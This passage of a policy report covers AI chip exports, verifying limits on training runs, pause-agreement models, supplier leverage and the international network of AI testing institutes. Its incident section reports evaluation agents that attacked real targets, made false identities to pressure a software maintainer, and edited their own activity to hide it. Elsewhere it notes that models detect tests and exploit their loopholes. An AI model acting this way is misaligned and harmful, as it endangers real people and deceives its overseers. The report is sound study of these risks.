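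Critics are less sure that the ties will hold. Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that they fear the Emirates could rent computing power to Beijing. The November remote-access rule now covers part of that risk. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to another clause, which promises to "favorably review" export applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from a company affiliated with the Trump family. This raises the question of whose interests Washington serves when it decides who gets chips, though it doesn't show that the investment influenced the rule.

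The risk of strengthening a rival depends mostly on who operates the chips. Emirati officials would struggle to train a frontier model on an OpenAI cluster in Abu Dhabi without OpenAI's staff and software. Qatar, however, could use the chips for QAI to support a strong follower, and the United States could not easily take them back. A hundred thousand of these chips would be ten times as many as South Korea wants for its frontier programme, though only about 3% of Leicht's estimate.

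American policy lets compute spread to other countries while keeping most of its operators American. Eight of the companies on the Emirati list are based in the United States, as are the operators for two-thirds of Qatar's chips. The policy adds governments that could inspect or shut down a data centre without adding as many rival labs. The conditions published so far cover who can use the chips, but they don't require users to test their models or limit the size of their training runs.

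### How inspectors could check a training limit

Much of the same information would help governments verify a limit on training. They would need to know where the chips are before they could check what the chips are doing. A scheme might work like this:

1. Each country declares its AI chips and large data centres. Inspectors compare the declarations with sales records from Nvidia and production records from TSMC and the memory makers.
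2. Inspectors visit the sites and count the chips, while satellite images and electricity use help them find sites that nobody declared.
3. Developers carry out large training runs only in data centres that have agreed to audits, and keep records of each run.
4. Inspectors check some of the records against the chips themselves.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for the last step. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. A developer would later have to show which data and settings had produced it, and an inspector could repeat a small part of the training to see whether the result matched.

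Inspectors could detect a large forbidden training job by checking a small random sample of chips. Suppose a group of countries has a million chips, and 10,000 of them are running such a job. An inspector who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 10,000. This is true whether the chips are in one country or ten, provided inspectors can sample from all of them. Adding host countries therefore needn't require many more checks, but it does require more governments to let inspectors in. If one country with 100,000 chips refuses, a developer could run the forbidden job there.

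It is harder to tell what a permitted chip is being used for. Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or running one, but that safety research is difficult to distinguish from capabilities research. The two kinds of research can overlap, and labs move the same chips between them. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to check than a rule that allowed large runs only for safety research.

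The Chip Security Act, one of several bills that members of Congress hope to attach to this year's defence budget, would require exported chips to include location verification. If Nvidia built this into every chip, a dozen new host countries would get the same technology at once. But a system under American control might not satisfy China, or even the Emirates, so a treaty would probably need a way for other governments to check the location data.

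### How growing compute shortens an agreement

A pause on AI development can become harder to sustain over time, even if it is well verified and everyone obeys it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. The gap between their AI systems stays the same, but each month a country that decided to cheat would have more compute to do it with.

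In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind the leader when the pause starts. If it cheats, it advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing what the leader already knows, which initially accounts for 81% of its progress. The follower has less left to absorb as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months, twice the original lag. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute. After two years of pause, a follower that cheated could therefore catch up in less than six months.

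The leader has to discover the cheating within that time and restart its own programme. Gan's illustrative payoffs for each country are 2.5 if both comply, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time. A country caught in time ends up in the race and gets 1. If p is the chance of being caught in time, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2p, so compliance is at least as good when p is about 32% or more. As the time available shrinks, the countries have to spend more on monitoring to keep p that high.

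They will spend only so much on monitoring, because each gains only 1.5 more from cooperating than from racing. At the price Gan assumes, monitoring uses up that whole gain once the time to catch up falls to 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Time a cheat needs to catch up | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | Yes |
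| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | No |

The agreement to pause stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. Halving the price of monitoring delays this to month 31.8, but doubling it means the countries never agree to pause. If the leader needs one month to restart after finding a breach, the date comes sooner, at month 14.8. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research delays it to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both sides.

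All of these dates would be too early for Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Their agreement would need either to become cheaper to monitor over time or to limit the growth of compute as well as its use.

How long an agreement between countries lasts depends on how fast compute grows. Gan has a formula for two equal countries that each need a 12-month lead to gain a decisive advantage. If compute doubles every six months, their agreement lasts until month 12.4. Epoch AI's current estimates give one slower rate and one faster rate. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, and at that rate the agreement would last until about month 17. The world's capacity to run AI agents, counting all the chips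 sold to date, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. That is a doubling every five and a half months, and at that rate the agreement would last until about month 11.5. The faster rate may be the better guide if AI agents do most of the research, although Epoch AI expects it to slow.

More labs with their own compute would shorten these catch-up times. A follower six months behind the leader can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much compute and doesn't need to absorb the leader's ideas. Deterring such a follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which in Gan's example costs too much for an agreement to start. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement would become possible again. A national lab that depends on copying American methods is therefore less of a threat to a pause than an equally advanced one with its own large data centres.

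Gan invented the payoffs, so the dates are much less reliable than the direction of the effect. Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader resumes work after 36 months and still reaches the final level of capability first. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat. The model has just two countries, so it can't show how a third would affect their willingness to pay for monitoring.

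In Gan's model, the supply of chips grows regardless of what the countries agree to. Real governments could slow that growth, and the advantage from cheating would then grow more slowly too. A pause agreement could cap deliveries of new chips as well as training runs, but this would require the cooperation of the countries that make the chips.

### What the supplier countries could demand

The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea can each interrupt the production of AI chips without hosting a frontier lab. In principle they could use this power for safety, for example by agreeing that chips made with their machines or materials can go only to data centres that accept inspections. Such a rule would affect American labs even if Congress never passed a safety law.

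The United States already passes some obligations down the supply chain. Under its export rules, chip factories have to treat certain advanced chips as restricted unless they can show otherwise, which gives them a reason to examine their customers. Supplier countries could copy this approach, but a condition set by the Netherlands would have to pass from ASML to TSMC, then to Nvidia, the data-centre operator and the lab, and someone would have to enforce it at each step.

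The Netherlands and Taiwan have so far shown little sign of wanting to use their control over chip supplies to enforce limits on AI training. The Netherlands has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019 and later restricted some older machines, but it did both under American pressure. ASML also owns part of Mistral, so a strict limit on training could cost it money as an investor as well as a seller of machines. Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa in September 2025, in a dispute over its diplomatic office there, and suspended them within days. Taiwan's main interest is American protection against China, and roughly three-quarters of TSMC's revenue comes from North America.

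Japan's experience shows how using a chokepoint can weaken it. In July 2019 it tightened exports of three chip-making materials to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. South Korean companies found other suppliers and expanded production at home, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. An EUV machine would be much harder to replace than a chemical, but export restrictions would give buyers a similar reason to look for alternatives.

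South Korea could probably disrupt the supply of AI chips sooner than the Netherlands could. If ASML stopped shipping machines, TSMC could keep making chips on the ones it had, at least until they needed parts or repairs. Without South Korean memory, Nvidia would run short of finished products once it had used up its stocks. But Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories in China that need American permission to import equipment, so the United States could retaliate quickly. South Korea's plans for a frontier lab also depend on Nvidia, which gives it another reason to avoid a dispute over chips.

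Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" for a frontier lab that several middle powers would build together. If the United States blocked the lab's chip supply, these countries would withhold EUV machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory chips. Leicht hopes Nvidia would then lobby Washington to let it keep selling chips, since it needs those supplies to stay in business. He calls this a highly risky bet because it would use up leverage the countries might want for something else. He also doubts that Japan or South Korea would reliably join, which could leave the group without its quickest means of retaliation.

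The shield is meant to keep chips coming, so it would make the new lab harder for Washington to stop. That would help a country that feared American power but hurt one that wanted a few labs to agree on a limit. The same threat could instead support a demand for inspections, which would be more believable from countries without a frontier lab because they wouldn't seem to be slowing a competitor. Winter-Levy recommends such leverage, but to make Washington reluctant to cut off access to American models. A country can't safely use the same bargaining power for chips, model access and safety at once.

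If supplier countries do impose safety terms, they are more likely to begin with inspections than with a cap on new chips. Inspections would add paperwork but might not reduce sales, whereas a cap would directly reduce the revenue of ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix. Host countries such as the Emirates or Qatar could also require safety tests as a condition of operating there, but they would risk losing the next data centre to a neighbour.

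### Nuclear exporters and the leak from Urenco

Governments faced a comparable problem in the 1970s, when the United States was losing its dominance of civilian nuclear exports and a country that disliked one exporter's conditions could try another. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The next year West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors along with technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, either of which can produce material for a bomb. France agreed to sell plutonium extraction plants to South Korea and Pakistan.

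In response, seven of the exporters, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 to coordinate. The group, later known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published common guidelines in 1978, under which members would require international inspections of what they sold and show restraint in selling the most sensitive technology. France had already dropped the South Korean sale under American pressure, and it withdrew from the Pakistani one in 1978. West Germany went ahead in Brazil, but the two countries completed only part of the plan.

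New suppliers thus weakened controls at first, and then gave everyone a reason to agree on them. Agreement was easier because the group was small and both sides in the Cold War feared new nuclear states, but it still took a shock to bring it about. The next big improvement also followed a shock. The group extended its rules to many goods with both civilian and nuclear uses only in 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme.

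One of the worst leaks of nuclear technology came from a project that European countries had set up partly to depend less on American enriched uranium. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Urenco in the early 1970s to enrich uranium in centrifuges, which spin gas at very high speed. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor, helped translate confidential German designs. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with knowledge of the centrifuges and of the companies that supplied their parts. Pakistan used this knowledge to build a bomb, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

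Urenco's owners were close allies who wanted to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but their subcontractor still wasn't secure. A shared European AI lab, or one with data centres in several countries, would similarly give spies more sites and contractors to target, and the least secure of them could expose everyone's work. The damage might also come faster, since a thief can copy a model's weights in hours, while Pakistan took years to build working centrifuges from the designs Khan stole.

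The supply of advanced chips is better protected than the supply of centrifuges was. Khan could buy many centrifuge parts from ordinary European engineering firms, but nobody can assemble an EUV machine that way. The number of nuclear suppliers also grew in the 1970s, whereas spreading data centres to more countries today leaves the number of advanced chipmakers about the same.

In other respects, AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Most countries without nuclear weapons have signed a treaty promising not to build them, and inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. No similar treaty covers advanced AI, and the same chip can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model. The country with the most control over the chip supply is also competing to build the most advanced AI, unlike a nuclear exporter that already had the bomb and wanted to keep others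 from getting it.

The number of chips that inspectors need to worry about also changes over time. For decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency has treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. The compute required for a given level of AI capability, however, keeps falling as training methods improve. If it fell to a third of its previous level each year, a model that takes 30,000 chips to train today would need about 1,100 in three years, few enough to fit in an ordinary data centre in almost any country.

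## What the network of government testing institutes can coordinate

As training gets cheaper, governments can learn less about what a lab can build from counting chips. They can also test models directly, and several have set up safety institutes to do so since 2023. Nine countries and the European Union have linked their institutes in an international network. The network helps them test in comparable ways but has no power over any lab.

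### What a tester needs from a lab

Britain set up its institute in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments could not make good policy on AI until they understood it better. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), says it had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025.

AISI tests whether a model can hack by giving it a task in a simulated computer network, such as finding a protected file. The model works as an agent, using software tools over many steps without human help. Testers run the task repeatedly, count the successes and read the logs for signs of cheating or a faulty task. The score depends partly on how much computing the agent may use. When AISI raised its usual limit, models solved harder tasks, and frontier models appeared to improve at a different rate.

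Testers need a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, because when the public version refuses to write an attack, they can't tell whether it lacks the ability or was trained to refuse. They also need access early enough for the lab to fix what they find. In return, a state tester can offer national security expertise that a private evaluator may not have, as AISI pointed out in 2024.

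Labs give this access voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI can't legally compel a company to share a model, and that changing this would take legislation. Labs still have reason to cooperate, because AISI's tests before release have found dozens of vulnerabilities that a lab would rather hear about from a tester than from an attacker. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in October 2025 working voluntarily with the British and American institutes on their safeguards.

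In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help companies develop practices that could later become formal standards, but says it does not want to mandate them. Among the network's members, the clearest exception to this voluntary approach is the EU, whose AI Office can demand access to models sold in Europe.

### A forum without powers

The network began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The founding mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes a forum for technical experts with four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries. The statement qualifies its promises in all four areas with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

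The statement doesn't let the network regulate a lab, compel access to a model or halt a release. It also doesn't oblige members to share their results. If the Japanese institute found a dangerous flaw in an American model, it could choose whether to tell the other nine members.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explained the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing, and announced that Britain would coordinate the network. The members dropped "safety" from the name, as the British and American institutes had done with their own names earlier that year. The new name fairly describes what the members do together, and it may also have made it easier for the Trump administration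 to stay.

AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight principles from the network's San Diego meeting. For example, testers should state the purpose of a test in advance, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, and report how uncertain the results are. The members had not settled how much to share, because a detailed account of a dangerous test can help someone reproduce the danger.

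They met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed their first best-practice document. It is for outside evaluators as well as governments. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers:

1. how to define what a test is for and choose suitable benchmarks;
2. how to keep results comparable, both in the settings used to run a model and in the scoring;
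3. how to get a model to perform as well as it can, where that matters to the purpose;
4. how to run the test, keep logs and find errors.

The Canadian institute argued for publishing as much as possible about a test while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or break a safeguard. The French institute advised those with little time or money to start by asking which decision a test could change. The network plans to work on AI agents next.

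A shared tool may improve consistency as much as the guidance does. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes, and evaluators in the United States, already use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests. A new institute that adopts it can repeat another country's test without rebuilding it from a written description.

### What the joint tests produced

The members have run three joint testing exercises:

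| Exercise | Participants | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, made-up answers and use of several languages |
| Early 2025 | Every member except the United States | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 on harmful requests in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Every member except the United States | Open and closed models working as agents, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking |

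The second exercise tested whether a model that is safe in English is also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including Farsi, Kiswahili, Korean and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and people checked the grades.

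The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI grader's reliability also varied, so an institute that relied on it alone could have judged an unsafe answer safe. The participants concluded that they needed translations adapted to local culture, clearer instructions for human reviewers and better checks on the grader. The exercise benefited greatly from having many countries involved, and none of them needed a frontier lab to take part. Kenya, for example, could contribute Kiswahili speakers who would notice when a translated request no longer made sense.

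In the agent exercise, Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud while Britain led the work on hacking. The participants cared more about problems with the tests than about which model did best, so the clearest result of all three exercises is better testing methods. Under the principles from San Diego, for instance, evaluators should consider different languages and cultures. There is no public sign that a developer delayed or withdrew a model because of a joint test.

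Britain and the United States have gone further as a pair. Under an April 2024 agreement, they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Their results differed on whether o1 was better at hacking than earlier models. The American institute found that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model it tried. The British institute used a different set of challenges, and o1 solved 36% of its apprentice-level tasks, compared with 46% for the best earlier model.

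The two results could differ without either being wrong, because the tasks and testing set-ups differed. But if an international agreement required labs to pause when a model's hacking skill passed a certain level, a government that wanted its own lab to continue could cite the lower result, while its rivals could cite the higher one. If more countries had labs, more governments would have a reason to pick the test that suited them. Agreeing on a method before anyone knows the results would make that harder.

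### The American framework and the queue to test

While the network was writing guidance, the United States built its own testing system, which came from the 2 June executive order on reviewing models before release. Officials finished the system by early August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that labs can choose whether to take part.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says that under the order, national security agencies write a classified benchmark of hacking skill. If a model passes a secret threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before any "trusted partner" receives the model. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation objects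 that outsiders cannot catch mistakes and that the order gives no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It wants federally funded research centres to assess the standards independently.

| | International network | American framework |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Methods for testing any advanced AI | Hacking skill |
| Who can see the methods | Anyone can read the guidance | Cleared officials |
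| Access to unreleased models | None of its own | Up to 30 days, if the lab agrees |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Secrecy is useful because developers could train a model to do well on a published benchmark, and attackers could learn from it. But secrecy also keeps the other nine members of the network from repeating the test, so if the US government told them that a model was safe, they would have to trust its finding.

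In September the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until American agencies had reviewed them. Anthropic had already launched a new model, Mythos 5.1, for a group of American organisations without giving it to AISI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official who gave the reason as "Because they’re American companies". The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

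The request seems to have covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Once a model was on sale, AISI could use it like any other customer, but customers don't get a version with the safeguards off.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work. The network had no formal way to help. One member had asked labs to stop sharing with another member, the coordinator, and neither had broken the network's rules.

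Governments understandably want to test their own companies' models first, but this becomes harder to manage if several want to go first. Five 30-day reviews would take 150 days in sequence but only 30 in parallel, and no lab with a close rival would willingly wait five months. The network could arrange for its members to test in parallel, or to divide the work so that one looks at hacking and another at biological weapons.

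The institutes would then have to accept some of one another's results. Aviation regulators do this, but the Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of relying too heavily on the manufacturer's home authority. A sensible compromise would be to have one foreign institute repeat the most important tests.

### Whether a home lab helps the tester

South Korea has several model developers, but as of August its institute hadn't tested any model before release. Britain owns no frontier lab, yet its government was the only one outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for testing in the spring, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A country can therefore get early access without owning a frontier lab, and having developers nearby doesn't guarantee it.

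Money and skilled staff may explain more. The Star puts AISI's budget at £360 million, presumably over several years, while its American counterpart has about $10 million this year. Google DeepMind's London office has helped AISI with staffing, but it is harder to show that the office brought better access to models. AISI has a research agreement with DeepMind, but it has worked just as closely with Anthropic and OpenAI, which are based in San Francisco.

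The September request showed the limit of relying on expertise. American agencies could go first because the companies were American, even though Britain had the better-funded institute. Britain has expertise to trade but no model that American testers need permission to test. If France had a frontier lab, its institute could offer American testers early access to French models in exchange for early access to Claude.

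France could also tell its lab to keep its models in the country until French officials had finished testing them, as Washington did with Anthropic and OpenAI. New labs would therefore give more governments access to models that they could share or withhold. Their choice would depend on whether they had agreed on terms before the first dispute.

There is no well-documented case of an institute softening its findings to protect a domestic company, but this is weak reassurance because most institutes are young and outsiders would struggle to recognise a softened report. The incentive exists where a ministry has invested in the lab. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain could be an honest broker in technical disputes partly because AISI isn't the product of either AI superpower. If Britain bought DeepMind, other countries would have less reason to trust it in that role.

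### Who is missing

The network's membership only partly matches the places where companies and governments are building advanced models or paying for them:

| Place | Some of its developers | In the network? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Google, Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes |
| China | Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai | No |
| South Korea | Motif, LG AI Research, SK Telecom | Yes |
| France | Mistral | Yes, and also through the EU |
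| Japan | Noetra | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | TII, G42 | No |
| Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN | No |

A new frontier lab in Seoul or Paris would have a local institute that already used the common methods, but a lab in Abu Dhabi might not. The founding statement includes a promise to engage with countries in every region but no procedure for admitting them, and the network still has its original ten members.

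China's absence from the network matters most, because its labs are the closest to the American ones in capability. According to The Star, China has an institute similar to the British one, so there is a body the network could invite. Members can download and test Chinese open-weight models without permission, but they learn nothing this way about models a Chinese lab is still using only internally.

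Some governments outside the network take part in a looser project, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report. The nominators include China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates but not the United States, although many American researchers contributed. The network includes the United States, which has the leading labs, but not China, its main rival, so neither group includes both governments.

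G42, Naver and LG AI Research were among the companies that reviewed drafts of the report, so some of the developers backed by governments outside the United States and China also had input. The report recommends no policies, and the experts on the panel gave only technical feedback, which probably makes it easier for rival governments to take part. An agreed account of the dangers is useful before negotiations, but it doesn't commit anyone to act on them.

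Bengio and colleagues report that most efforts to manage AI risk are voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions have made some practices law. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. An institute can follow the best available guidance and still miss a dangerous ability. If several institutes use the same method, they may all miss it, so the network needs some variety in its tests as well as a common core.

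### When a test attacked real people

Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The source was an AI agent that was supposed to be solving a hacking challenge in a simulated network but had been acting against real targets on the internet.

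AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of the challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, going beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created false identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

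AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters to measure what a capable attacker could do, so the agents hadn't broken out of their test environment. Nobody had told them to stay away from real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led an agent to treat going beyond the intended task as the only way to solve the challenge, but other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. The activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. After the alert, AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

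AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs the tests, and it resumed most of the work. It also used the accident as the basis for a test of other models. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The institute published a technical report. It also warned GitHub, which hosted the software project, and contacted others affected. It investigated with Anthropic and OpenAI, and planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes its new precautions for others doing similar work. But the institute's incident report doesn't mention warning the other national institutes directly.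 It may have warned them privately, but the network has no published rule requiring it to.

Such a warning would have been useful, because AISI says its settings were common practice among evaluators. The network's first guidance had appeared only two days before the agents began their attacks. The topics AISI lists from it concern accurate and comparable results, and none is specifically about keeping an agent contained. In November the Australian government published advice on containment. *Securing AI testing environments* recommends limiting an agent's permissions, rehearsing an emergency shutdown and not relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. But other members of the network don't have to follow this national advice.

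Common security standards would matter more if frontier labs spread to more countries. Each government with a lab would probably want its own institute to test dangerous versions of models, and a lab might refuse to hand them over if it thought one of those institutes was careless. Repeating tests also multiplies the danger. In one set of 122 trials, 10 runs included attacks on real targets. If ten institutes had each run the same trials under the same conditions, they could have expected about 100 such runs in total. They could learn much of the same from one secure test if the institute that ran it shared the logs.

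## China's labs as the existing test of a second centre

Most claims about how a frontier lab in Paris or Seoul would affect coordination are predictions. China already has strong labs that the American government can't command, so its example offers some evidence. The case is hard to learn from because China is also America's main military rival, and the two countries would distrust each other even without AI.

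### The measured gap

The best open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two models from 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

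AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, each needing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. It also had them attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Chinese model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
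| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The headline range leaves out V4-Pro's poor result on the network. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

In July the British and American institutes jointly tested a newer Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. On a separate test of 41 flaws in Chrome, the best American models took full control of the target 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

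The gap may be closing faster on some long tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a set of hacking scenarios that no publicly tested model could solve at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later.

AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking skill that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. At the measured lag, open models would match it between August and November. Kimi K3 fell short of that level in July, which is consistent with the estimate but doesn't confirm it.

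### What followers do during a pause

While Chinese open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, defenders with access to the closed ones can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar skills from a model without safeguards. If American labs paused in January and Chinese labs kept their usual pace, Chinese open-weight models would match the paused American models at hacking between May and August. The pause would still help defenders, who could prepare for a fixed level of skill instead of a rising one. But by autumn, the most dangerous new models could come from labs outside the pause.

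The real American lead may be longer than the measured one, because AISI compares release dates. If American labs hold their models back three months longer than Chinese labs do, their real lead is three months longer than AISI's measurement.

Distillation works in the other direction. The follower asks the leader's model many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model on them. This is cheaper than training the model by trial and error. In January 2025, DeepSeek showed how well distillation works, using its own R1 as the teacher. It trained two copies of a mid-sized model. The copy trained by trial and error scored 47% on a mathematics competition, and the copy trained on R1's answers scored 73%.

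American companies say Chinese labs distil their models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic said that the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's work, and finds some support for the accusation in Kimi K3's test results. One possible reason for those results is that Claude's public versions refuse to write many attacks, which would leave Moonshot few examples to copy. None of this shows how much of the Chinese labs' progress comes from distillation.

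A pause in development doesn't stop distillation if the leaders keep selling their models. Suppose a follower six months behind could match a paused leader in six months through its own research. If distillation made its progress 50% faster, the follower would catch up in four months. As in Gan's model of a pause, the follower would have little left to copy once it caught up, so distillation can help it catch up but not pull far ahead.

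Leading labs can make their models harder to copy by blocking suspicious accounts, hiding the models' reasoning or keeping the best models private. These measures also reduce what foreign customers and independent testers can see. A Chinese lab trying to catch up by copying can therefore give American labs a reason to be less open with everyone else.

### What people said about China, and what changed

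China's labs have certainly given Americans an argument for speed. It is much harder to show that they made American labs go faster.

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released a new model, o3-mini, four days later. The company had already said in December that o3-mini would come out around the end of January, so the release date is weak evidence that OpenAI was responding to R1.

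Fear of China also can't explain most of Congress's inaction on licensing AI models. In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license powerful models. When Senator Ted Cruz asked him in May 2025 how a system of prior approval would affect the race for AI, Altman called the idea "disastrous". By then, Congress had gone two years without coming close to passing a licensing law.

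Politicians who cite China don't always win. In 2025, supporters of a ban on state AI laws said the United States needed it to beat China, but the Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. President Trump pursued much of the same goal that December with an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Trump also repealed President Biden's AI order on the day DeepSeek released R1, but he had promised to do so months earlier.

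In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that talk of a race to superintelligence comes mostly from the United States. They cite a congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project-style programme and Mark Zuckerberg's call in August 2026 for measures that "slow geopolitical rivals". They see no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They also doubt that Washington has consistently behaved as if it were racing, since it has loosened controls on some chip exports to China.

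The evidence from China is mixed. A 2017 government plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In September 2025 the head of Alibaba, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the company's long-term goal. A secret state programme would leave few public signs, though a government hiding one would probably not let the labs involved publish their best models.

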